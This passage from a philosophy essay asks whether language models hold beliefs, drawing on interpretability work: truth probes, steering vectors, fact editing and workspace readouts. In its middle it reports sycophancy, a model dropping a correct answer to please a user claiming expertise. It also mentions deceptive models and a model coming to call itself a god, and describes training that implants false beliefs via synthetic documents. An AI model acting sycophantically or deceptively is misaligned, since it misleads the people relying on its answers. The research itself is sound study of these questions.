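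They don't claim that large models use the same mechanism, but they found a similar effect in Llama-3-8B, which gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. If their explanation is right, a truth direction forms because tracking truth helps a model with its training task, and not just because of how researchers choose their sentences. But in their simplified setting, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often in the training data.

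### Plausible, popular or true

Any property that coincides with truth in the training sentences could produce the same probe. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including being true and easy to verify online, being socially acceptable to assert, and being believed by most Westerners. Researchers can rule out such a property only by using sentences that are true but lack it, or that have it but are false.

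Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes merely detect plausibility, meaning how probable the model rates a text. In negated sentences, the more probable text is more often false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. They also trained probes on text with no factual content, in which the last token was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely. These plausibility probes did well on sentences for which truth and probability are correlated, and worse than chance on some for which they are not. Probes trained on truth did well on both kinds, at least in the larger models, so they must have been detecting something besides plausibility.

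Popularity is harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they can't tell truth from common belief. Misconceptions, which are popular but false, would separate the two. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's direction scored about 0.66 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.80 on CounterFact. The lower score might mean that the direction partly tracks popular opinion, but such a small model could easily have learned the misconceptions itself, in which case a marker of its beliefs should label them true. A better experiment, which none of the studies described here ran, would use misconceptions that the model reliably rejects when asked but can identify as popular. If the probe labelled these as true, it would be tracking popularity.

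### Whose truth?

A language model is trained largely to predict what people will say, so tracking what they accept as true could improve its predictions. To test whether probes detect this, Farquhar and colleagues inserted the opinion of a character called Alice into each film review, saying at random that she thought it positive or negative. CCS probes on Chinchilla then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers when the topic was a company and were accurate on everything else. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes in the first experiment might only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the final answer. That explanation doesn't work for the subtler version,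 because Alice never states an opinion about the text.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on labelled statements, using a larger and more recent model, Llama-3.3-70B. The statements were definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical, and probes trained on one kind generally did well on the others. This suggests that the kinds share a direction in the model, but that direction may track something broader than truth, such as whether a sentence is correct or acceptable by the standards that apply to it. The direction groups "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" with "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which counts as true because it is true in the story, and "I told the jury the correct information", which gets a positive label because the behaviour it describes is ethical.

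The same probes mostly failed to detect two kinds of dishonesty, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophancy, which Ying and colleagues tested by asking the model a science question and then asking it again on behalf of a user who claimed to be an expert and favoured a different answer. The probes could barely detect when the model had changed its answer to please the user. The later training that turns a model into an assistant may be part of the reason. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the model before that training and 0.62 in the model after it.

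The other test separates literal truth from what the user expects. Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and followed this with true and false statements. They labelled the *false* statements honest because the user had asked for them. A probe for literal truth should therefore score close to 0, and a probe for what the user expects close to 1. A score near the middle fits neither. A direction that had reliably separated true from false sentences no longer did so once the model was told to pretend.

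Ying and colleagues stress that a general direction still exists. When they trained one probe on all the datasets, it did well on every one. They infer that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for a single kind of statement. But the shared probe can't be detecting literal truth, because doing well on both the pretending task and ordinary facts requires it to classify the same true sentence as honest in one context and dishonest in another. It might not correspond to any single feature of the model either, because a probe can combine several narrower directions into one. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility, partly because steering along the general direction made the model slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

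This matters for premise 1 because a representationalist distinguishes believing something from pretending or supposing it. If a marker flips whenever the model starts to play a part, it marks at best what is correct within that part. There is evidence that models contain more information than this. The wrongly answered questions that misled UnifiedQA didn't mislead the CCS probe. When Farquhar and colleagues added Alice's opinion to the reviews, a probe trained with labels could still recover the real sentiment, so the activations contained both the sentiment and Alice's opinion of it. But a probe can be trained to read either one equally well, and its success doesn't show which, if either, is the model's own view.

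## When a decodable pattern is a representation the model uses

Premise 2 of the argument against dispositionalism is that a model's truth-related states cause its belief-like behaviour. A successful probe shows that a researcher can work out from the activations whether a sentence is true, but the model may not use that information, so the probe can't establish the premise.

### Labels from a coin toss

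Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of a hundred cities and labels every sentence about a city by how its coin landed. A probe trained on some of these sentences may well predict the labels of others about the same cities, because the activations contain information about which city a sentence mentions. But the model can't be using the labels, since the researcher made them up after the model was trained. Researchers call this a control task. If a probe does almost as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, its success on the real ones is poor evidence that the model uses what it decodes.

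A probe can also memorise its training examples. Each activation in Llama 2-7B contains 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe can fit any labels on up to 4,097 such activations, unless the activations line up in some special way. Researchers therefore test probes on new sentences, and some also train probes on shuffled labels. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) reports this second check for 12 language models, using probes for what the models represent about other people's beliefs. The probes did no better than chance with shuffled labels, so they couldn't simply learn any labels they were given.

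Passing this check only shows that the information is there. That is enough on the weakest concept of representation. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a level at which an internal state represents anything it carries information about, whether or not the information affects behaviour. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited or anxious they are. Representationalists about belief need more. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, a system can carry a great deal of information about something without having any state whose role depends on what the state is about. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire. Dretske, whose account of representation Schwitzgebel said he liked, distinguished this kind of information from representation.

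### Harding's conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of a text, such as whether a noun is plural. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

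Researchers can easily test whether a model uses a pattern that encodes grammar. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that has just read "People" and should give "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word. If researchers change the activation from plural to singular and "is" becomes more likely, they have good evidence that the model was using the pattern they changed to predict the verb.

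The misrepresentation condition exists because a representation should be able to explain mistakes as well as successes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates this with a small network that compares pairs of inputs, which might stand for faces. One internal variable normally tracks whether two faces have the same expression. If a flawed version of the network treats two different expressions as the same and then gives the wrong answer, it is natural to say that it misrepresented the faces, which helps explain the error.

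The same idea helps interpret the errors of truth probes. When a probe classifies a false sentence as true, either the probe has misclassified the model's internal state or the model represents the sentence as true. If the model then answers as though the sentence were true, the mistake is probably in the model.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions similar to Harding's first two but rejects the one about misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. It also objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task. This objection matters more for belief. A model might use a truth marker when asked to label sentences as true or false but not when booking a hotel. It would then be odd to call the marker a belief, because someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France can use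 that fact for almost anything.

### Swapping Chicago for Toronto

Researchers have to interfere with a pattern to find out whether a model uses it. Marks and Tegmark began with a method called patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples, a true sentence about Tokyo marked "TRUE" and a false one about Hanoi marked "FALSE". The prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which the model had to label. They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last sentence true, and saved the activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from the Toronto run and recording how much more probable the model made "TRUE" than "FALSE".

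Patching activations made a large difference in three places. The activations over the city's name probably encoded which city it was. Those just before the answer encoded the answer, and could be decoded directly into words like "true". Marks and Tegmark suspected that the third group, over the sentence's last word and full stop, stored whether the sentence was true. But a patch copies everything in an activation, including any information about Toronto, so patching couldn't isolate the effect of truth.

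### Adding a truth direction

They used steering for that. They trained a probe on one subject, such as the locations of cities. They then scaled the probe's direction $\theta$ so that adding it to the average activation for false sentences would give the same probe output as the average activation for true ones. Next, they gave the model two labelled sentences about the meanings of Spanish words and a third to label. If the third sentence was false, they added $\theta$ to the activations at its end, and if it was true, they subtracted $\theta$. The later layers then processed the altered activations as usual.

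Marks and Tegmark measured the model's preference as the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Let $PD^+$ be the average of this difference over true sentences, $PD^-$ the average over false ones, and $PD^-_*$ the average over false ones after steering. The normalised indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

The denominator is the gap between true and false sentences without steering, and the numerator is how much of that gap steering closes. If the average is 0.7 for true sentences and −0.8 for false ones, and steering raises the average for false ones to 0.475, the effect is 1.275 ÷ 1.5 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false sentences "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. Swapping the plus and minus signs gives the measure for making true sentences look false.

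These are some of the effects they found:

| Sentences used to find the direction | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller" | mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
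| Likely and unlikely text | mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mass-mean direction from sentences about cities worked well in both models, even though the sentences it altered were about Spanish. Damage to the model does not explain this well. If steering had only disrupted the model's processing and left the two labels equally likely, the effect in the example above would have been 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.53. Several of the weaker effects in the table are no bigger than that.

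The logistic probe classified the Spanish sentences about as accurately as the mass-mean probe did, but the logistic direction had much less effect in the smaller model. A direction that is good for reading a property can therefore be poor for changing it. Someone who tried only the logistic direction might have wrongly concluded that the model hardly used the information.

### What a changed answer shows

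The direction from likely and unlikely text is a problem for premise 2. Probes trained on such text classify truth poorly, yet in the smaller model this direction was much better at making false sentences look true than the direction from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish sentences (*r* = 0.95). If so, a changed answer shows that something along the direction affects what the model says, but not that it is truth. Negated Spanish sentences would make a better test, because the true ones tend to be less probable. A truth direction should still push the model towards "TRUE" on those sentences, but a plausibility direction shouldn't.

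Steering can also produce activations that the model would never compute on its own. Later layers might respond to these in a way that has little to do with how they handle ordinary sentences. Marks and Tegmark reduced this risk by shifting activations only far enough to move the average for false sentences to the average for true ones. Patching reduces it too, because the model did compute the copied activation, although for a different sentence. Neither method removes the risk, since the altered activation no longer matches the rest of the text.

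*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun 2025), a master's thesis posted in February 2026, lists unnatural activations among several possible reasons why steering often fails. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality, such as whether it would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each set, Braun averaged the differences between the two answers' activations across 250 pairs, then added the result to the model's activations while it answered 500 new questions. This made the intended answers more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions, a share that ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the set.

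Marks and Tegmark's effects are averages, so some sentences could have moved the wrong way. An effect close to 1 leaves less room for this than an effect of 0.6. Truth may also be easier to steer than personality. Braun found steering more reliable when the 250 differences pointed in similar directions, and concluded that a single direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour. A representationalist could accept this and still look for a more complicated representation.

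Braun computed the steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. Two vectors for the same behaviour could be almost at right angles, yet vectors from all seven kinds of prompt worked about equally well on average. If very different directions have much the same effect, successful steering with one of them doesn't show that it is the direction the model uses.

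Braun's thesis also contains a possible example of information that a model encodes but doesn't use, though the evidence is weak. On a set of questions where steering worked badly, a linear classifier could still completely separate the activations for the two answers. But Braun fitted the classifier to those same 1,000 activations, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so the classifier could probably have separated them under any labels. Control tasks are designed to detect this problem.

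### Four criteria for belief

Even a state that carries information about truth and affects a model's answers might not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling such a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means being right about most of the things the model ought to know. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. But a model trained only on lies might have a marker that was consistent, applied to every subject and guided everything it wrote, yet was nearly always wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein see the philosophical appeal of requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence, which might let this marker count, but they choose accuracy because it is much easier to test. Their criterion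 is therefore better as a way of finding beliefs than as a condition on having them, since a person brought up on lies still has beliefs, even though they are false.

A coherent state conforms at least roughly to logic and probability, and also works for sentences joined by "and" or "or". A marker would fail this criterion if it tagged "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether estimates of models' conditional beliefs, obtained with a probe, satisfied four inequalities to within a hundred-millionth. No more than 0.206 per cent of the pairs tested satisfied all four in any combination of model and subject. Perfect coherence is too strict a standard, since people would surely do badly by it too, so it is more useful to measure how far the estimates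 are from coherence.

Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across topics. A model would fail this requirement if it marked truth along one direction for cities and another for plants, or if it used a single direction but reversed it for some topics. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, since researchers could do little with a marker if they had to find it again for every sentence.

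The use criterion requires the model to rely on the state, in the way appropriate to belief, when it produces its output. An accurate, coherent and uniform marker would still fail if the model computed it but didn't use it. This criterion is the hardest to test because nobody knows the overall procedure by which a model turns its beliefs into text. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but use them differently. Labelling sentences "TRUE" or "FALSE" is a small part of what beliefs are for, so the experiment with Spanish words tests only a small part of this criterion.

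Meeting one criterion isn't enough either. Azaria and Mitchell selected their probes for accuracy, and Burns and colleagues trained theirs for a kind of coherence, but both sets did badly on sentences containing "not". Neither a marker of sentence length nor a marker for plurals is a belief, though the first might be uniform across topics and a model uses the second.

### The criteria applied

Mendozza and Søgaard applied all four criteria in a paper for the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They used linear probes with controls on models of the same general kind as ChatGPT. Some probes read the main vector that each layer passes to the next. Others read the output of a single attention head, one of the many components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones.

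The large models did well on accuracy, since the probes were strongly sensitive to truth. Steering reliably changed the models' behaviour, as the use criterion requires. Coherence was only moderate. The coherence tests used calibrated probes, whose probabilities match how often the sentences are true, and also tested probes on different sets of sentences from those they were trained on. For uniformity, training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for individual attention heads.

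The results for attention heads help representationalists, who want to find a representation in an identifiable part of the model. A head's output has far fewer dimensions than the full activation, so a probe is less able to fit arbitrary labels. But a head that carries information about truth may only be passing on what another part of the model computed. The result on uniformity is weaker than it looks, because a probe trained on many subjects can combine several narrower directions into one, as Ying and colleagues noted.

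The truth marker's coherence was only moderate, whereas Smolin and Wilder found that highly capable models behave quite consistently when asked about the same case in different ways. The two studies ran different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. But if a model's behaviour were more coherent than its truth marker, something besides the marker would have to be producing the coherence, and a representationalist would have found only part of the belief.

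The steering experiments are enough to establish a modest version of premise 2. States that carry information about truth, or about something closely correlated with it, affect how models answer when asked whether a sentence is true. The argument against dispositionalism requires that these states affect behaviour as widely as beliefs do, which no one has yet shown.

### Minimal functionalism

Mendozza and Søgaard give "minimal functionalism" as one account of belief that their results fit. Functionalists identify a mental state by its role, and a minimal version presumably requires only the core of that role. For belief, that core would include tracking the truth and guiding behaviour.

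This doesn't favour representationalism, because people on both sides of the dispute can be functionalists. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists accept some form of functionalism about belief, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which cites Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. Schwitzgebel's dispositionalist account is also close to functionalism. Dispositionalists can agree more easily with functionalists who require less of inner states.

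According to Friedman and Duede, researchers usually look for beliefs inside a model by listing the functions that common sense gives to belief and searching for an inner state that performs them. If they find one, they conclude that the model has beliefs. A dispositionalist can apply the same list to the whole model. On this view, Marks and Tegmark changed what the model was disposed to say by altering the basis of that disposition, much as heat treatment can make glass less brittle. A steering experiment would have the same result whether a belief is the state that performs these functions or the condition of having some such state.

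Uniformity is the criterion of Herrmann and Levinstein's that a dispositionalist has least reason to accept. The others have counterparts in behaviour, since a believer gets most ordinary facts right, mostly avoids contradicting itself and acts on what it believes. But its behaviour doesn't require it to encode truth in the same way for cities as for plants. Herrmann and Levinstein adopted uniformity for practical reasons, though, which a dispositionalist can accept without changing their view of what beliefs are.

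## Whether models store beliefs in the way representationalism requires

Premise 3 of the argument against dispositionalism is that a model's truth-related states are the kind of state that representationalists identify with belief. Ludwig denies this in *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, a set of slides for a philosophy course at the Sorbonne. He argues that language models spread what they know over billions of weights, and concludes: "Nothing in their architecture satisfies Presence, Discreteness, or Specificity." Representationalists would then have to deny that models have anything like beliefs, however well they behave, or stop requiring discrete stored representations. If Ludwig is right, language models are evidence against representationalism. But he argues from the general design of models, and some experiments on their internals favour representationalists more than he allows.

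### One mark for every sentence

A truth direction can't satisfy Presence on its own. If Cynthia believes that there is beer in the fridge, Presence requires her to have a representation with that content. But a truth probe uses the same direction for "Paris is in France" as for every other sentence, and its score doesn't indicate what the sentence means. Similarly, someone who saw only a teacher's ticks on an exam paper would know how many answers were right, but not what those answers were.

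A truth direction yields scores only for claims the text has raised, so it isn't a store with an entry for each thing the model believes.

A representationalist may reply that the tick is still important, because the belief relation is supposed to be the same for every belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum read the "boxes" of the belief-box metaphor as relations to a representation, and a truth direction might be such a relation. In a simplified picture, the activation at the end of a sentence with the content P is

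$$h = c(P) + s(P)\,\theta$$

where $c(P)$ encodes what the sentence means and the number $s(P)$ is how strongly the model marks it as true. The belief would be $c(P)$ together with a high $s(P)$, and a hope could share $c(P)$ but lack the mark. Researchers would then have to find $c(P)$ separately, and show that later layers use it as a premise because $s(P)$ is high.

The internal mark of truth seems to cover too much to be the belief relation, though. Ying and colleagues found that one direction in a model's internal representations groups truths of physics with truths about Frodo, but a person can know what Frodo carried without believing that he existed.

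Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give another reason for doubt. They assume for the sake of argument that models represent the world, and ask whether any of these representations are beliefs. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you are not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they lead to bad predictions, and a simple but false picture of the world might sometimes predict text better than the truth. They conclude that such a model arguably has no beliefs. But they think it could acquire them through further training in which people reward truthful answers, because truth would then be one of the aims of its states.

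On this account, the same truth direction could be part of a belief in a chatbot but not in the base model it was made from. Psychofunctionalists needn't accept this, because they define belief by what a state does, and the direction might play the same role in both models. But anyone who thinks belief aims at truth would have to know how training shaped the direction as well as what it does now.

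### Who is the nurse?

Researchers have made some progress in finding the content of a model's representations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, give a model a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and try to decode the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from its activations. The probes have to recover which name goes with which job, because a list of the concepts in the text would be the same if Greg and Laura swapped jobs. To do this, they use a part of activation space in which the vectors for "Greg" and "nurse" are more similar than those for "Greg" and "physicist".

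This comes much closer to Presence than a truth direction does, because the probe recovers a particular content with identifiable parts. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that the part of activation space that holds such connections moves in a regular way from one text to another and keeps its structure when researchers shuffle the text, so the pattern isn't tied to one text. In one of the paper's examples, the reader has to work out that a CEO is female from sentences about who lives where, against the stereotype that CEOs are men.

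It is less clear that models keep an up-to-date picture of everything a text describes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports experiments with texts about objects in seven boxes, each followed by a question about one box. One set of probes was used to predict the location of each of 100 objects (one of the seven boxes or "not present"), and another to predict only which objects were in the box in question. The activation at the last token did not encode the state of all the boxes, and the results favoured the hypothesis that the model works out the contents of only the box in the question.

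These probes read only the activations at the last token, but the model can also use its activations at earlier tokens. It may therefore have a record of each sentence without a summary of where everything has ended up. That would satisfy Presence for what the text states, but the model's belief about a box's current contents would be tacit, derived when a question requires it.

### Facts in the weights

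Most of what a model seems to believe is not in the text it has just read, so any standing beliefs would have to depend on its weights. The best-known attempt to find facts there is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They gave a model the start of a factual sentence and added noise to the vectors for the sentence's subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Some of the largest effects were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

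Meng and colleagues treat a weight matrix $W$ in these layers as a memory. A vector $k$ for the subject goes in, and a vector $v = Wk$ for something the model knows about the subject comes out. To make the matrix return a different vector $v^*$, they change its weights. Leaving out a correction for how much the vectors of different subjects overlap, the change is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

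An invented example with two facts shows how this works. Let the Eiffel Tower be (1, 1) and the Colosseum (1, −1), and let Paris be (3, 1) and Rome (1, 3). The first matrix below returns Paris for the Eiffel Tower and Rome for the Colosseum. The second is the result of moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

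The edit changed all four numbers in the matrix, but the matrix still returns Rome for the Colosseum. Before the edit, it stored both facts without a separate place for either.

Discreteness, as Schwitzgebel presents it in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, requires only that a representation be either present or absent, with brief or rare exceptions. Ludwig takes it to rule out a "distributed or holistic pattern" as well, so he is wrong to infer that a model has no stored representation of a fact just because its knowledge is spread over many weights.

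A dispositionalist can also draw some support from the example. The matrix has a disposition to produce the vector for Paris when it receives the one for the Eiffel Tower, but it doesn't contain the Paris vector. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would presumably count this as storage, since they use the word in the sense that applies to any computational system. But the model would then be storing a readiness to compute a representation, which is quite different from storing a fully formed sentence.

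Edits of this kind also change less than a change of belief normally would. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that the associations run in one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layers where this method located a fact were not a useful guide to which layers were best to edit. If researchers can rewrite a fact by changing weights elsewhere, a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores it.

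Later work has tested whether an edited model draws the right conclusions. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues give an example: a model told that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also infer that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Models changed with the editing methods they tested often failed to make such inferences. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues had more success by training models on many artificial documents that took a false claim for granted. The models often used the claim in related reasoning and maintained it when challenged, and truth probes gave similar results for the claim and for genuine knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic facts about the world remained fragile, and direct edits to the weights didn't implant claims as deeply.

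A representationalist can explain the failed edits by saying that the model still has many old representations that conflict with the new one. That explanation is reasonable, and Presence doesn't imply that one representation is enough to make someone act like a believer. But it also means that these experiments haven't found a single stored item that accounts for a belief. The change that looked most like a new belief came from training on many documents, and nobody chose which weights the training would alter.

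### Between present and absent

Discreteness fits the weights badly, because training adjusts them by small amounts. In the example with the two monuments, making only half of the edit gives the Eiffel Tower the value (2, 2), midway between Paris and Rome. The old association does not disappear at any single step. Later layers could still turn such a mixture into a definite answer, so a representationalist might look for discreteness in the activations instead.

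Truth scores come in degrees too, but this doesn't count against Discreteness, because a middling score might mean that the model fully represents a sentence and is only moderately confident that it is true.

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported something more like a set of separate items. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer $\ell$ they computed how a small change in an activation affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, averaged over a thousand texts:

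$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Gurnee and colleagues use a method they call the J-lens to assign a direction in activation space to each token in the model's vocabulary. They can then read an activation as a short list of words that it tends to make the model produce. About 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain.

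According to that theory, information enters the brain's workspace suddenly, in a process called ignition. Gurnee and colleagues saw some competition for places in the model's workspace but couldn't tell whether information enters it as suddenly. They also found that a model can use a property without the property's name appearing in the workspace. When asked to continue a story set in the past, a model chose verbs in the right tense, but the word "past" entered the workspace only when the model was asked when the events happened. A representationalist can accept this, because Schwitzgebel's definition allows a representation to be present in one subsystem and absent from another. So the evidence is compatible with Discreteness in the workspace but doesn't establish it, and gives little support for Discreteness in the weights.

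### From Dallas to Austin

According to Kinematics, beliefs interact because of their contents and produce new beliefs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report a process like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The prompt didn't mention Texas, but they found a group of features inside the model that represent it. When they replaced the activity of these features with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. So its original answer depended at least partly on its representation of Texas.

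In a language model, researchers can test whether an answer is stored or derived by looking for the intermediate step and changing it. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could run such a test on people's beliefs. The Texas experiment suggests that the distinction between core and tacit beliefs does apply to language models, although Ludwig says it "has no purchase" there because all of a model's outputs come from the same weights. But the distinction may well not be sharp, since Lindsey and colleagues also found a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, which means the model partly derived the answer and partly had it stored.

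Other evidence comes from the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, "nine" in later ones and "seven" later still, even though the model wrote only the sentence it was copying. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, models still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but they struggled with more complex reasoning.

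However, Texas and nine are concepts, which can't be true or false, and kinematics concerns beliefs, such as the belief that Dallas is in Texas. In the Dallas experiment, the model goes from a representation of Dallas to one of Texas, and then to one of Austin. The experiment doesn't show the model retrieving a sentence with the content that Dallas is in Texas. On this picture, its belief that Dallas is in Texas is a readiness to go from the first representation to the second, which again sounds more like a disposition than a stored sentence.

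In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) experimented with whole statements. They gave Llama 2-13B a premise, such as that December is during the winter for New York, followed by a hypothesis that the premise supported or contradicted. They then pushed the premise's activations towards "false" along a truth direction, and used the same direction to estimate the probability that the hypothesis was true. This probability fell by up to about ten percentage points for supported hypotheses and rose for contradicted ones. The model must have been using the relation between the premise and the hypothesis, because damage to the model wouldn't explain why the same push had opposite effects.

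This experiment provides the best evidence here for Kinematics in anything like Schwitzgebel's sense. It also supports the idea that a truth direction is part of the belief relation, since a premise had less influence when the researchers weakened its mark. But the effect was modest, and because the premises were sentences in the prompt, the experiment doesn't show standing beliefs interacting. It also doesn't involve desires or actions, which Kinematics covers too.

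### Which representation did the work?

Specificity requires that there be a definite answer about which representations produced an action or an inference. Researchers can often find this answer for concepts. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed the word "soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "Rugby".

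They also split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the workspace and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the outside part. The model's report of a concept therefore depended on an identifiable part of the representation, which is the kind of fact Specificity requires.

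But Specificity is about beliefs with closely related contents, which the workspace may not distinguish. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, point out that a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. They gave three open-weight models sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats someone or someone treats a doctor, varying the word order and grammar so that neither revealed the roles. Linear probes on the full activations identified who was doing what to whom almost perfectly. Probes on the workspace did little better than chance, and worse than probes on a random part of activation space of comparable size.

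Steering the three models along a direction for these roles changed what two of them reported about who had acted, but it affected how they assigned the roles no more than equally strong steering in irrelevant directions did. Removing the ten most active workspace directions specifically damaged role assignment in only one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. So the models represent who did what to whom, but mostly outside the part of their activations where researchers can most easily read their reasoning. A representationalist who wants beliefs with sentence-like structure would have to look in the rest of the activations, as Feng and colleagues do.

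None of these experiments addresses the Problem of Causal Specification, Schwitzgebel's puzzle about which of a billion similar beliefs caused Cynthia to go to the fridge. A researcher could test this by telling a model that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door and asking it to plan an evening for a guest who wants a beer. If changing the model's internal representation of the brand altered only its answers about the brand, and changing its representation of beer altered the plan, the problem would have a definite answer in that case. If every change affected all the answers a little, Schwitzgebel's comparison with the causes of the First World War would look apt.

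### Marks that change during a conversation

Even a good candidate for the belief relation has to be fairly stable. In January 2026, Lampinen, Li and colleagues, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, reported that truth directions often aren't. They gave Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions with each of the two possible answers, and trained a probe to score the factual answers higher. Where $\phi(q, a)$ is the score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin for a set of questions is

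$$M = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

with $a_i^{+}$ the factual answer and $a_i^{-}$ the other one. A negative margin means that the probe scores the false answers higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 99 to about 12 per cent, as expected, and the margin became negative. The probe might have been tracking the answer the user wanted, so they trained new probes on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together to find a direction that marked factual answers whether or not the model was reversing them.

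Lampinen and colleagues then replayed to Gemma two conversations that other models had produced. In one, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The factual answers to general science questions kept their higher scores throughout this conversation. On questions about chakras, the non-factual answers came to score higher, and Gemma's own answers changed too. Gemma got 78 per cent of these questions right without the conversation and none right after it, while its accuracy on general questions remained at 95 per cent. The other conversation, about whether the model was conscious, had a similar effect, although the right answers to those questions are more open to dispute. The reversal also occurred when the researchers held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version, and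 the smallest version they tested, with 4 billion, showed little change.

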